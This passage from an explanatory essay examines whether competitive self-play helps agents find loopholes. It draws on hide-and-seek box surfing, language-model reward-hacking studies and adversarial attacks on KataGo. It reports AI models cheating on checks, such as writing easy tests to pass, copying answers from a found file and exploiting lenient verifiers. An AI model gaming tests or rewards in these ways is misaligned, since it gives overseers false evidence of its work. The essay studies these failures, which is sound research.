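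Baker and colleagues could have tested directly in 2019 whether seekers needed a learning opponent to discover surfing. They had policies from each of the six stages, which they used in their follow-up tasks. They could have frozen the hiders from the fourth stage, continued training one group of seekers against them and another against hiders that kept learning, and recorded when each group began to surf. A third group of untrained seekers, also facing the frozen hiders, would have shown how much the earlier stages mattered. If the experienced seekers found surfing at the same rate in both groups and the untrained ones never did, competition would have mattered because of the skills it taught earlier.

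For a control without an opponent, the designers could put a target in a sealed shelter, lock the ramps at the edge of the arena, leave the boxes loose, and reward the agent for seeing the target. In one follow-up task, which came fairly close to this, a lone agent had to lock four boxes in a hidden order across three rooms without doors. But each room had a ramp for climbing over the walls, so the agent could succeed without surfing on a box.

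The lone agent would also need as much practice as the competitors had. All the hide-and-seek agents shared one neural network, so an episode with three players on each side gave that network the experience of six agents. A lone agent trained for the same number of episodes would therefore have much less experience to learn from. Its training batches would also have to be the same size, because hide-and-seek runs with the smallest batches never reached ramp defence.

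Finally, someone would have to count the exploits across many runs. Baker and colleagues based their account of the six stages on only three runs. Suppose they had added three runs without an opponent, and surfing had appeared in all the competitive runs and none of the others. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs contain the exploit, and only one puts all three in the competitive group. If competition made no difference, this split would still occur by chance one time in 20.

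Kanitscheider and Edwards ran each method at least eight times in a version of the game with a single room in one corner. They had enlarged the arena to make discoveries harder, reasoning that agents find new skills when they happen to handle an object in a way that helps them. When the boxes and ramp started in random places, only 60% of runs reached ramp use and 25% reached ramp defence. When a second learning program chose the starting places, favouring layouts where the players predicted their own rewards badly, every run reached both stages. The opponents were learning in all of these runs, so competition alone did not guarantee even the ordinary strategies.

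In the original experiment, box surfing took nearly four times as many episodes to appear as ramp use did. In 2019, it would have been very expensive to do enough runs to compare how often agents discover box surfing with and without an adapting opponent. That may be why nobody seems to have made the comparison.

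## How much is due to episodes, compute and capability

The seekers in the hide-and-seek experiment took about 380 million episodes to learn box surfing. Any agent that practises for that long will come across some very unlikely events, so the exploit's late appearance doesn't show that the seekers needed an opponent to find it.

### Rare discoveries in long training runs

If episodes are independent and each gives the agent the same small chance p of coming upon a loophole, the earlier formula for the chance of finding it within N episodes simplifies to

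P(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the chance p of finding the loophole in any one episode is one in 100 million, an invented figure. Even without competition, the agent would have a 22% chance of having found it after 25 million episodes, about when the hiders learned to build forts. That chance would rise to 63% after 100 million episodes and 98% after 380 million. Someone watching such a run would probably see nothing for tens of millions of episodes and then a sudden new trick, which they could easily mistake for a response to whatever the other team had just learned.

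If the chance were constant, separate runs would find the loophole at very different times. With the same p, a quarter of runs would find it within 29 million episodes, and another quarter would still not have found it after 139 million. If many runs found it soon after the same change in the opponent's play, the chance must have risen at that point. Baker and colleagues had only three runs, too few to measure the spread.

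### How skills and opponents change the chance

The chance is unlikely to stay constant, because box surfing takes four steps: moving a box to a ramp, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box, and riding it. Suppose an untrained agent has a one-in-100 chance of completing each step, given that it has completed the ones before. Its chance of completing all four is one in 100 million. Now suppose it has learned to move objects and climb ramps for other reasons, and completes each of the first two steps half the time. The chance becomes

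½ × ½ × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/40,000

and the agent will more likely than not have surfed within about 28,000 episodes. Learning two ordinary skills has made the discovery 2,500 times as likely per episode.

Opponents can give an agent a reason to learn those skills, as the hiders did when they built forts that seekers had to climb into. They also decide where the objects are. If the hiders lock a ramp at the edge of the arena, it can't slide away, so the seeker has a steady platform for stepping onto a box. If they lock every box as well, the seeker can't complete the first step, so it can't surf. The same opponent can therefore make an exploit easier to find at one stage of training and impossible at the next.

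Even so, the seekers could climb ramps by about 100 million episodes but needed hundreds of millions more to learn surfing. Perhaps they very rarely grabbed the box beneath them while pushing. They may also have surfed by accident many times before they learned to do it reliably. The formula gives only the chance of at least one discovery, and a single success may barely change what an agent does next.

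### Batch size and the value function

How much an agent learns from a rare success depends partly on the training method. In Baker and colleagues' standard set-up, each update to the neural network used a batch of 64,000 chunks of experience, each ten time steps long. With a network of 1.6 million parameters, the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion time steps), which took 34 hours. At that pace, a run would take about four days to reach box surfing.

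Halving the batch to 32,000 chunks barely changed the number of episodes needed, although training took longer because it required more updates. Runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged.

Small batches may have failed because useful new moves are rare. If one chunk in 10,000 contained such a move (an invented figure), a batch of 64,000 would contain about six on average, while a batch of 8,000 would usually contain one or none. Over the same number of episodes both learners would see equally many examples, but with small batches, random variation in thousands of unrelated chunks can obscure each example, and the next few updates may undo its effect. Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation. Still, the small-batch agents also faced learning opponents, so competition alone was not enough to take them to the later stages.

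The results also depended on the value function, a second network that predicts how much reward an agent can still expect. Training reinforces actions that turn out better than the prediction. In the standard set-up, the value function receives information about the whole arena during training, while the agents receive only what is in view. When the researchers limited the value function to the agent's own view, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps with the same amount of compute. Without information about whether the hiders have sealed their fort, the value function probably can't distinguish a seeker's bad luck from bad play.

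The number of training episodes is also different from the amount of compute. The researchers compared their network, which used a mechanism called attention to relate objects to one another, with a simpler one that had a similar number of parameters. The attention network needed fewer episodes but slightly more time, because each update required more calculation.

These results measure progress to later stages of the game and provide little evidence about finding loopholes. The researchers measured how long agents took to reach ramp defence, or ramp use where the agents got no further. Both are ordinary strategies that come before surfing. Seekers have little reason to surf in a run that never reaches ramp defence, so such a run provides no evidence about how hard surfing is to find. Each change also affected both hiders and seekers, and better training could help hiders block exploits as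 much as it helps seekers discover them. To isolate discovery, researchers would have to vary the batch size for seekers alone in the test against frozen hiders proposed earlier.

### Measuring the chance directly

Language models make it easier to estimate the chance of an exploit before training begins, because researchers can sample thousands of answers and count how many contain it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, did this with a small model that learned to solve mathematics problems. Another language model acted as the verifier, which decides whether an answer earns reward, and there was no opponent. Some verifiers accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated

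exposure = answers per training step × share that use the pattern × share of those that the verifier accepts

Each training step used 256 answers. If 4% of answers used a pattern and the verifier accepted half of those, the pattern would receive about five rewards per step.

The model rarely produced such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers contained any of the patterns, and in three runs that began without extra examples, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. The researchers therefore added different amounts of each pattern to the data used to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. An exploit then took hold in 12 of 33 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. Predictions based on the verifier's acceptance rate alone were right in only six of those 12 runs. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until the exploit took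 hold.

This is good evidence that the number of attempts matters, as the discovery formula implies. But an exploit became established only after the model had been rewarded for it between 234 and 804 times. If a hide-and-seek agent needed even 234 successes, and its chance of success stayed at one in 100 million per episode, it would have to play more than 23 billion episodes on average. The threshold may be very different in hide-and-seek, and the chance rises as an agent learns from its successes. Even so, an agent could first discover an exploit long before the exploit becomes established.

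Difficulty mattered as well. The exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, even patterns with high exposure did not spread. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and gives each accepted answer a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of the eight that the verifier accepts. An exploit that is the only accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5. If the verifier accepts six of the eight, the same exploit gets only about 0.5.

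A sealed fort could have a similar effect in hide-and-seek. Nearly all of the seekers' ordinary attempts to get in fail, so an accidental success stands out, whether or not the hiders are still learning.

### The order and length of practice

The same amount of practice can have different results depending on the order of an agent's tasks. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which language models solved programming problems and could also cheat. In one version, the instructions mentioned a test function without showing it, so a model could write its own easy test and pass it. The researchers recorded the first training step at which a model cheated in at least half of its answers.

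Models tended to reach that point sooner with more attempts per problem, as we would expect from the discovery formula. But a model that cheated more before training sometimes took longer to reach it. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within each run, while Deng and colleagues compared models and training set-ups, so their results don't contradict each other.

Deng and colleagues then built a program to predict how cheating would spread and used it to choose four new ways of ordering the same problems. In real training runs with these orderings, cheating became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary ones. Starting with easy problems tended to make cheating dominant sooner. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems are left until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

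An autocurriculum also tends to start with easy challenges, so rivalry could make an exploit appear sooner by ordering challenges from easy to hard. Researchers could test this by saving the hiders' policies throughout a normal hide-and-seek run and replaying them in order against a new team of seekers. The hiders would still become more skilled over time, but not in response to the new seekers. If the new seekers found surfing as quickly as the original ones, the order of challenges would be enough to explain the effect.

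A single date for a behaviour's onset can also be uncertain. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of one training set-up to predict the median onset in five others, the average error was about 24%. The date for box surfing comes from even fewer runs.

More training doesn't always produce more exploits. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) doubled training on an easy set of coding problems from 400 to 800 steps, and the rate of cheating stayed almost the same. This may be because a model that has settled on an honest way to solve easy problems tries little else, so its chance of finding an exploit falls almost to zero instead of staying constant. Like the repeated searches in the ice hockey game, this result suggests that practice helps an agent find exploits only while it still varies what it does.

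### Capability and flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more, mainly by making the agents' neural networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger. The agents trained in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Each agent trained on one of nine proxy rewards, which differed in some way from the true reward the designers cared about.

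In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to lower true reward. In four of these, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size, which the paper calls a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let cars join the main road and slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the joining cars altogether, which kept traffic on the main road fast but left the passengers in those cars stuck.

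The researchers also tried other ways to make agents more capable, each in one environment. Longer training in Riverraid first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. Finer control of the cars lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same. More virus testing, which gave the pandemic agent better information, slightly lowered the true reward.

Almost all of this evidence concerns reward misspecification. The traffic simulator worked as intended, and the fault was in rewarding speed. But Pan and colleagues also found an environment loophole in Riverraid, where they had rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents, which had no rivals, exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the rest of the simulation continued. Pan and colleagues do not report whether larger networks found the bug more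 often, so their paper doesn't show how network size affects the discovery of loopholes of this kind.

More recent studies of language models differ on whether exploitation rises or falls with model size. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited its reward in 8% of cases, while models from three families with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so in 45% to 50%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the same weak verifier. All three exploited it, but stronger judges gave the larger models' answers higher scores.

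Two other studies found less exploitation in stronger models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, the exploitation rate fell as models grew to 32 billion parameters, but the lowest rate was still 11.9%. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, and the stronger agents' scores dropped less on the hidden ones.

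One way to reconcile these results is that more capable models earn more from both loopholes and ordinary play. A very weak model may not understand the verifier well enough to exploit it. A somewhat stronger one may be able to exploit the verifier before it can solve the task, so it has a lot to gain from cheating. A model that can do both has less reason to cheat. Exploitation would then rise with capability and later fall, until someone set harder tasks. None of these studies tests the whole pattern, and they measure exploitation in different ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, declines to infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

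There is more support for the claim that harder tasks lead to more exploitation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text games with built-in exploits, and the rate of exploitation rose with difficulty for most of the models and games. In the two-player games, changing how the prompt described the opponent made little difference. No model in the comparison trained against an adapting opponent, so it doesn't test whether that kind of training affects exploitation.

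### Agents that start with knowledge

If an agent already knows what a ramp is for, the number of episodes it plays is a much weaker measure of how hard ramp use is to discover. *AgentGarten*, published in October 2026, returned to hide-and-seek with agents based on GPT-6 Astra, a large language model. One hider prepared the arena, then handed control to one seeker. The agents saw first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its own attempts and wrote down lessons, some with code, for the next round.

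The hiders were building shelters from panels by round 4, within 20 games. The seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10, within 50 games. In one game, a seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. In the 2019 experiment, the same two strategies took about 25 million and 100 million episodes, respectively.

The researchers warn against treating the two sets of figures as a direct ratio of sample efficiency, which would make the new agents more than a million times as efficient. Their abstract still calls the difference a substantial gain in learning efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random networks and had to discover how objects move. The new agents already had general knowledge of tools and space, and mainly had to learn to apply it through the images and controls. They also had far fewer players and objects to manage,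 and they could reason about a failure in words before trying again.

The *AgentGarten* report describes no simulator exploit by either side. This is only weak evidence that the agents were less inclined to use one. They played very few games compared with the 2019 agents, and the report describes no round in which hiders locked the ramps away, the situation that made box surfing worthwhile for the original seekers. The physics may also differ enough to prevent surfing. A future agent of this kind that does surf might have read about it, since accounts of the 2019 experiment have been public for years.

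Prior knowledge of an exploit can come from very little data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on about 15,600 examples before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the examples showed a model exploiting its reward, but these greatly increased how much the models did so later. Without them, most of the models had shown little tendency to exploit the reward. Llama 3.1 8B almost never did so even after training on them, so knowledge of an exploit does not always lead a model to use it.

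Practice on other tasks can also affect what a model tries on its first attempt. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office and programming tasks that contained shortcuts. One task required searching a large log file, which took about eight steps. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, instead listed the files in its folder, found one that contained the answers, and copied them in two steps. It had no opponent and no earlier episodes of that task to learn from.

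Thaman also compared two models built on the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers after pretraining, used shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The models' training differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. If it explains even part of the gap, R1-Zero's earlier reinforcement learning made it more inclined to use shortcuts before it began the new task. Counting only the episodes of the new task would leave out that earlier training and make the loophole seem much easier to discover than it would be for an agent with no earlier training.

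## What diversity of opponents and environments changes

Two agents can play the same number of episodes but get very different practice, because one may always face the same opponent in the same arena while the other faces many opponents in many arenas. Opponent diversity is the range of policies an agent plays against. Environment randomization changes the arena itself, such as where the walls stand or how many boxes there are. Researchers often vary both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. In hide-and-seek, for example, adding a second hider gives the seekers a different team to beat, but also lets the hiders build more in the same time.

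Changing the arena can change which loopholes an agent can reach, because environment loopholes are properties of the simulator, whereas changing the opponent mostly affects whether the agent benefits from using them.

### How self-play can go round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows why variety of opponents matters. If a self-play agent starts with rock and always trains until it beats its latest version, it switches to paper, then scissors, then rock again. A chart of those results would show constant success, even though the fourth version is the same as the first.

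One remedy is to make the agent play its past versions as well as the latest one. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. If the agent's history contains r rocks, p papers and s scissors, the total scores against that history are

rock: s − p, paper: r − s, scissors: p − r

After one rock, paper scores best. After one rock and one paper, paper is still best, with 1 point against 0 for scissors and −1 for rock. Scissors draws level only after one rock and two papers. The agent still moves from paper to scissors to rock, but it stays with each choice for longer each time, because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh. The three choices' shares of the history approach one third each, and no opponent can gain against that mixture. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out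 in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium.

A 2017 method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO) adds new opponents more deliberately. Leibo and colleagues explain that it builds up a table of how each strategy in a population does against the others. In each round, the method works out the equilibrium of the current table, finds a best response to it, and adds that response to the population. Rock-paper-scissors takes three rounds:

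1. The population contains only rock, and the best response is paper.
2. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best response is scissors.
3. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Nothing beats this, so the process stops.

In a larger game, each strategy is a neural network, and training finds only an approximate best response. The opponents stay frozen while each new strategy trains, and the mixture of opponents changes only between rounds. An agent can therefore keep facing new problems as the population grows, even if no opponent adapts during training.

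In 2019 the AI company DeepMind used specialist opponents to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. The main agents trained against a large league of players, including frozen copies of earlier ones. DeepMind also trained exploiter agents to find weaknesses, and these didn't need to be good all-round players. Some played only against the main agents, while others looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. DeepMind added frozen copies of the exploiters to the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them.

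A policy trained in a league can still have weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how exploitable several trained policies were in a two-player game by freezing each one and training a new agent against it until that agent stopped improving. Most policies from two-player training were harder to exploit than a policy trained alone, but the agent trained against the league policy still succeeded about 94% of the time.

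An agent can also become very strong through self-play without a population of opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an agent that trained this way and then stayed at the top of a strategy game's public one-against-one rankings for two months. Its ranking reflects its results against the people and programs that played it, and an opponent trained specifically to beat it might do much better than they did.

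### Randomized arenas in hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues trained their agents in games played with the current network, without past opponents or a population. Their appendix describes these games and mentions no store of earlier versions. They varied only the arena and the team sizes, and reduced this variety step by step to see how many of the six stages still appeared.

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
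|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Box surfing, the fifth stage, appeared only in the three settings with random walls. It appeared there whether or not the team sizes and boxes varied. This doesn't necessarily mean that varied arenas lead agents to loopholes.

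But removing the walls also made forts harder to build. In one of the paper's sample games, the hiders build a fort from two boxes and an existing wall. In the open, they need boxes on every side, which a lone hider may not have time to arrange. In two of the settings without walls, lone hiders ran away and used boxes as moving shields. Seekers that never face a fort have no reason to climb, and so no reason to surf. Teams of up to three hiders can share the work of building, which may be why they reached four stages without walls. If so, the larger teams helped because they could do more, not because team size varied.

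A better test would keep the walls but use the same layout in every episode. The researchers' simpler arena comes close, since its one room has fixed walls and only the door positions vary. Agents there still went through the first four stages, but they had little chance to surf. They couldn't lock ramps, so the hiders defended themselves by pulling the ramp into their room, which left the seekers nothing to climb. The absence of surfing there therefore provides little evidence about randomization.

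Baker and colleagues also didn't test the effect of training against past opponents. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compares controllers trained against only the latest adversary, against a random choice from all earlier adversaries, and against one that learns at the same time. Researchers could train hide-and-seek seekers in these three ways in identical arenas and compare how often each group learns to surf.

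### An attack on a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and, with enough search, plays far better than any human. Training its 2022 version took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a powerful graphics processor. If heavy self-play were enough to expose a program's weaknesses, KataGo should have had few easily exploited ones left.

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries to beat frozen copies of KataGo. Each adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its own network started with random weights, partly to encourage exploration, and it first played early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a later version or let KataGo search more. The opponents got stronger,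 but none of them learned from the games. This setup resembles the earlier proposal to replay saved hiders in order against new seekers.

The first successful attack depended on the scoring rules. The adversary secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in KataGo's territory elsewhere. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so it lost. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo.

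Of the attacks on KataGo, this one is the closest to an environment loophole, because it relied on how software scores a finished game. It is a loophole if the designers wanted Go as people play it, because the scoring is then defective. But if they wanted a simple rule that a computer can apply without dispute, KataGo passed too early, even though it had trained under that rule and could have learned to avoid the mistake.

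The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while this could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. As with Ofria's digital organisms, blocking one exploit led to the discovery of another. A new adversary, trained against the repaired program, learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

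The ring attack, which the researchers call cyclic, worked even when KataGo searched heavily. KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of games. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, later learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

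The cyclic attack exploits a weakness in KataGo's play, not an environment loophole, since the rules and the software worked as intended. The adversary is a poor player that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Why self-play missed the weakness

Wang and colleagues expected that self-play had already found the easy exploits and trained KataGo to resist them. Self-play may have missed the ring exploit because both players make the same mistake. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, its copy has no reason to attack it, and KataGo never loses a game that would correct the error. An adversary trained from a random network does not start with this error.

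*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found direct signs of such shared errors in two small games for which the correct result of every position is known. AlphaZero is the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo largely follows. In some self-play games, a player won from a position that loses against correct play, and the network then learned from that result as if the position had been good. Results from two small games can't show how common such errors are in Go.

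Self-play also aims to find the most robust strategies, not every way to beat a given opponent, as *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes. A player with one reliable way to win gains little from looking for others.

This result is mixed evidence on whether competition helps agents find loopholes. Years of self-play against an adapting opponent didn't expose KataGo's weakness, but an attacker trained against frozen opponents found it with a fraction of the compute. An opponent therefore doesn't have to adapt for an agent to find a rare exploit. However, the attacker had a precise target, access to KataGo's network and a carefully ordered series of opponents, none of which an agent learning alone in a physics engine has.

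### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. After this change, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, the adversary began to win again with a slightly different ring.

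Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the second, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's usual design. The table includes Wang and colleagues' earlier results for comparison.

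| Program | Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | practice from cyclic positions | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same practice | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same practice | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | practice from further positions | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
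| KataGo, separate version | nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | different network | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the programs searched to different depths. More search usually helped the programs defend. Against the December 2023 version, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The attacker that won 81% against the version with nine rounds of defence won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536.

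Only the gift attack was a new kind of attack. In it, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. So this attack too exploited bad play, although it depended on an unusual rule.

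The nine rounds of attack and defence are the part of the study most relevant to competition, because they formed a deliberate arms race. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the hardened KataGo. With enough search, KataGo usually learned to beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones. Yet every adversary in the series still attacked a ring, varying only its size, its position or the stones inside it. To a human player, these differences are slight and each attack is about equally easy to defend against. Nine rounds of competition had produced many versions of one exploit but no new kind. KataGo's developer similarly wrote in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the attacks on the hardened version and the transformer program were both still cyclic.

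Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is responsible. Playing an opponent that has the same strength and reasons the same way may discourage exploration and leave a program with a poor method of judging whether a group is safe. They suggest that PSRO might discover attacks like the cyclic one and train a program to resist them, but they did not test it. Training against a population of opponents may not be enough, since the exploiter had a 94% success rate against a league-trained policy, though in a different game. No later study appears to have produced a superhuman Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

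Part of the problem is the amount of compute needed to find attacks. During the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Once someone has found a fixed attack, defending against it takes little compute, so the researchers think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

### What a self-play win rate can hide

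*Territory Paint Wars*, published in April 2026, found a similar problem in a much smaller game than Go. Two agents, Pink and Green, move around a grid of 100 tiles and claim each tile they step on. An agent can also lock a tile so that its opponent can never take it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins.

By episode 12,000, Pink's win rate against a random player had fallen to 21.6%, although its results against Green stayed close to even. The paper says the two agents reached a Nash equilibrium between specialists. That can't be right if only winning counts, because an equilibrium strategy in a fair game wins at least half the time against any opponent, counting draws as half a win. The agents seem to have been in something more like the rock-paper-scissors cycle, where an agent's results against its current partner are no guide to its overall strength.

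As a remedy, in 20% of training episodes, a player that moved at random took Green's place. Across ten new runs, Pink won an average of 77.1% of its games against a random player at episode 12,000, with individual runs ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%.

This is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks, because the test opponent was the same random player that Pink had practised against. The result doesn't show that Pink would do better against an unfamiliar opponent. The collapse also appears to come from a single run. A fairer test would mix random play into the training and then evaluate the agent against other kinds of opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a broader mixture, with a league of strong players, past versions of the agent, and several fixed players that make typical human mistakes.

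Mixing opponents wasn't enough by itself, either. In another run, the researcher kept the random opponent but fed the network raw numbers instead of scaling them to a common range. By episode 8,400, Pink was winning 97% to 100% of its recent training games, but it ended up winning only 12.6% against the random player. A self-play win rate can therefore be misleading when it is very high as well as when it stays near 50%. A stable score between two training partners therefore doesn't rule out loopholes, since either agent may have begun to rely on something that would fail against any other opponent.

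### A wider search and a smaller payoff

Variety can make an agent more likely to discover a loophole and less likely to keep using it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault exists in only 1% of possible arena layouts, and that an agent in a faulty layout has a one-in-100,000 chance per episode of coming upon it. If the designers pick one layout at random and use it for ten million episodes, there is a 99% chance that the fault isn't there to find. The agent's overall chance of discovering it is about 1%. If they draw a new layout for every episode, the chance per episode is one in ten million, and the overall chance of discovery rises to

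1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 63%

But the loophole is now useful in only 1% of episodes. Suppose that, as in the sealed-fort example, trying it gains a seeker 168 points where it is useful and loses 80 elsewhere. If the seeker can't tell the layouts apart, always trying the loophole would lose it about 78 points per episode on average. The loophole would have to work in about a third of layouts before always trying it raised the seeker's average score.

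A seeker that can recognize a faulty layout avoids this loss. It can use the loophole there and play normally elsewhere, gaining an average of about 1.7 points per episode. Randomization then makes the exploit rarer, but using it still raises the seeker's score. The seeker also has fewer successes to learn from, so it may learn the exploit more slowly or not at all.

The same reasoning applies to opponents. The cyclic attack works very well against KataGo but loses to amateurs. An adversary that had to play both, and couldn't tell them apart, would do better with a more ordinary style if amateurs made up enough of its games. Varied opponents therefore protect against exploits that depend on one opponent's habits. A physics fault that works against everyone would stay just as useful, however many opponents the agent met.

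Box surfing seems to be a general exploit of this kind. Seekers need a ramp, a loose box and hiders worth reaching, but no particular arrangement of walls. Random layouts would therefore do little to stop the exploit from earning reward, and may have helped the seekers learn to do it reliably. Forcing a ramp through a wall at the right angle might depend more on the layout, although hiders still learned to do it.

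The source of the variety also matters. Another learning program that designs the arenas may find its own way to game the reward, as the task designer in PAIRED appeared to do by colluding with one of the players. Random layouts avoid this, but they don't target an agent's weaknesses, so they may take a very long time to reveal a rare one.

Researchers could measure both effects by planting two faults in a simulator, one present in every layout and one in only a few, then training some agents on a single layout and others on many, all against the same opponents. Under the simple model, varied training would uncover the rare fault more often, but agents would keep using it only if they could recognize where it worked.

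## What follows for open-ended training of more capable agents

In hide-and-seek, people built the arena and the agents then found its faults. Some language models now train on problems that a model writes, so the tasks change during training. In proposer-solver self-play, a model sets problems in one role and solves them in another. The verifier that checks the answers may be a program, a proof checker or another model. The method appeals to researchers because a proposer can supply easier problems that lead up to one the solver can't yet solve.

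The simplest reward for a proposer is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The solver's average reward is s, so the two rewards add up to 1 and one side's gain is the other's loss, as in hide-and-seek. But the proposer would then get the most reward by setting impossible problems. Designers can prevent this by giving it no reward when every attempt fails. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer then gets its highest reward, 7/8, from a problem that the solver solves exactly once. The two roles are no longer purely competitive, because the proposer gets a reward only if the solver sometimes succeeds.

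The flaws also tend to be in different places. A solver can earn reward for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and a proposer can earn reward for problems from which the solver learns nothing, but there is no collision code to exploit. Most of these flaws are reward misspecification under the repair test used earlier, because designers would fix them by changing what earns reward. Studies of such systems therefore give only indirect evidence of whether competition exposes faults in a simulator.

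### A proposer that games its reward

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In each round, the solver made eight attempts to prove each statement. For every statement it had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related one meant to be simpler, and the solver tried that as well. The proposer earned 1 − s for each new statement, but nothing if the solver never proved it or if it was among the easiest 30% in that round.

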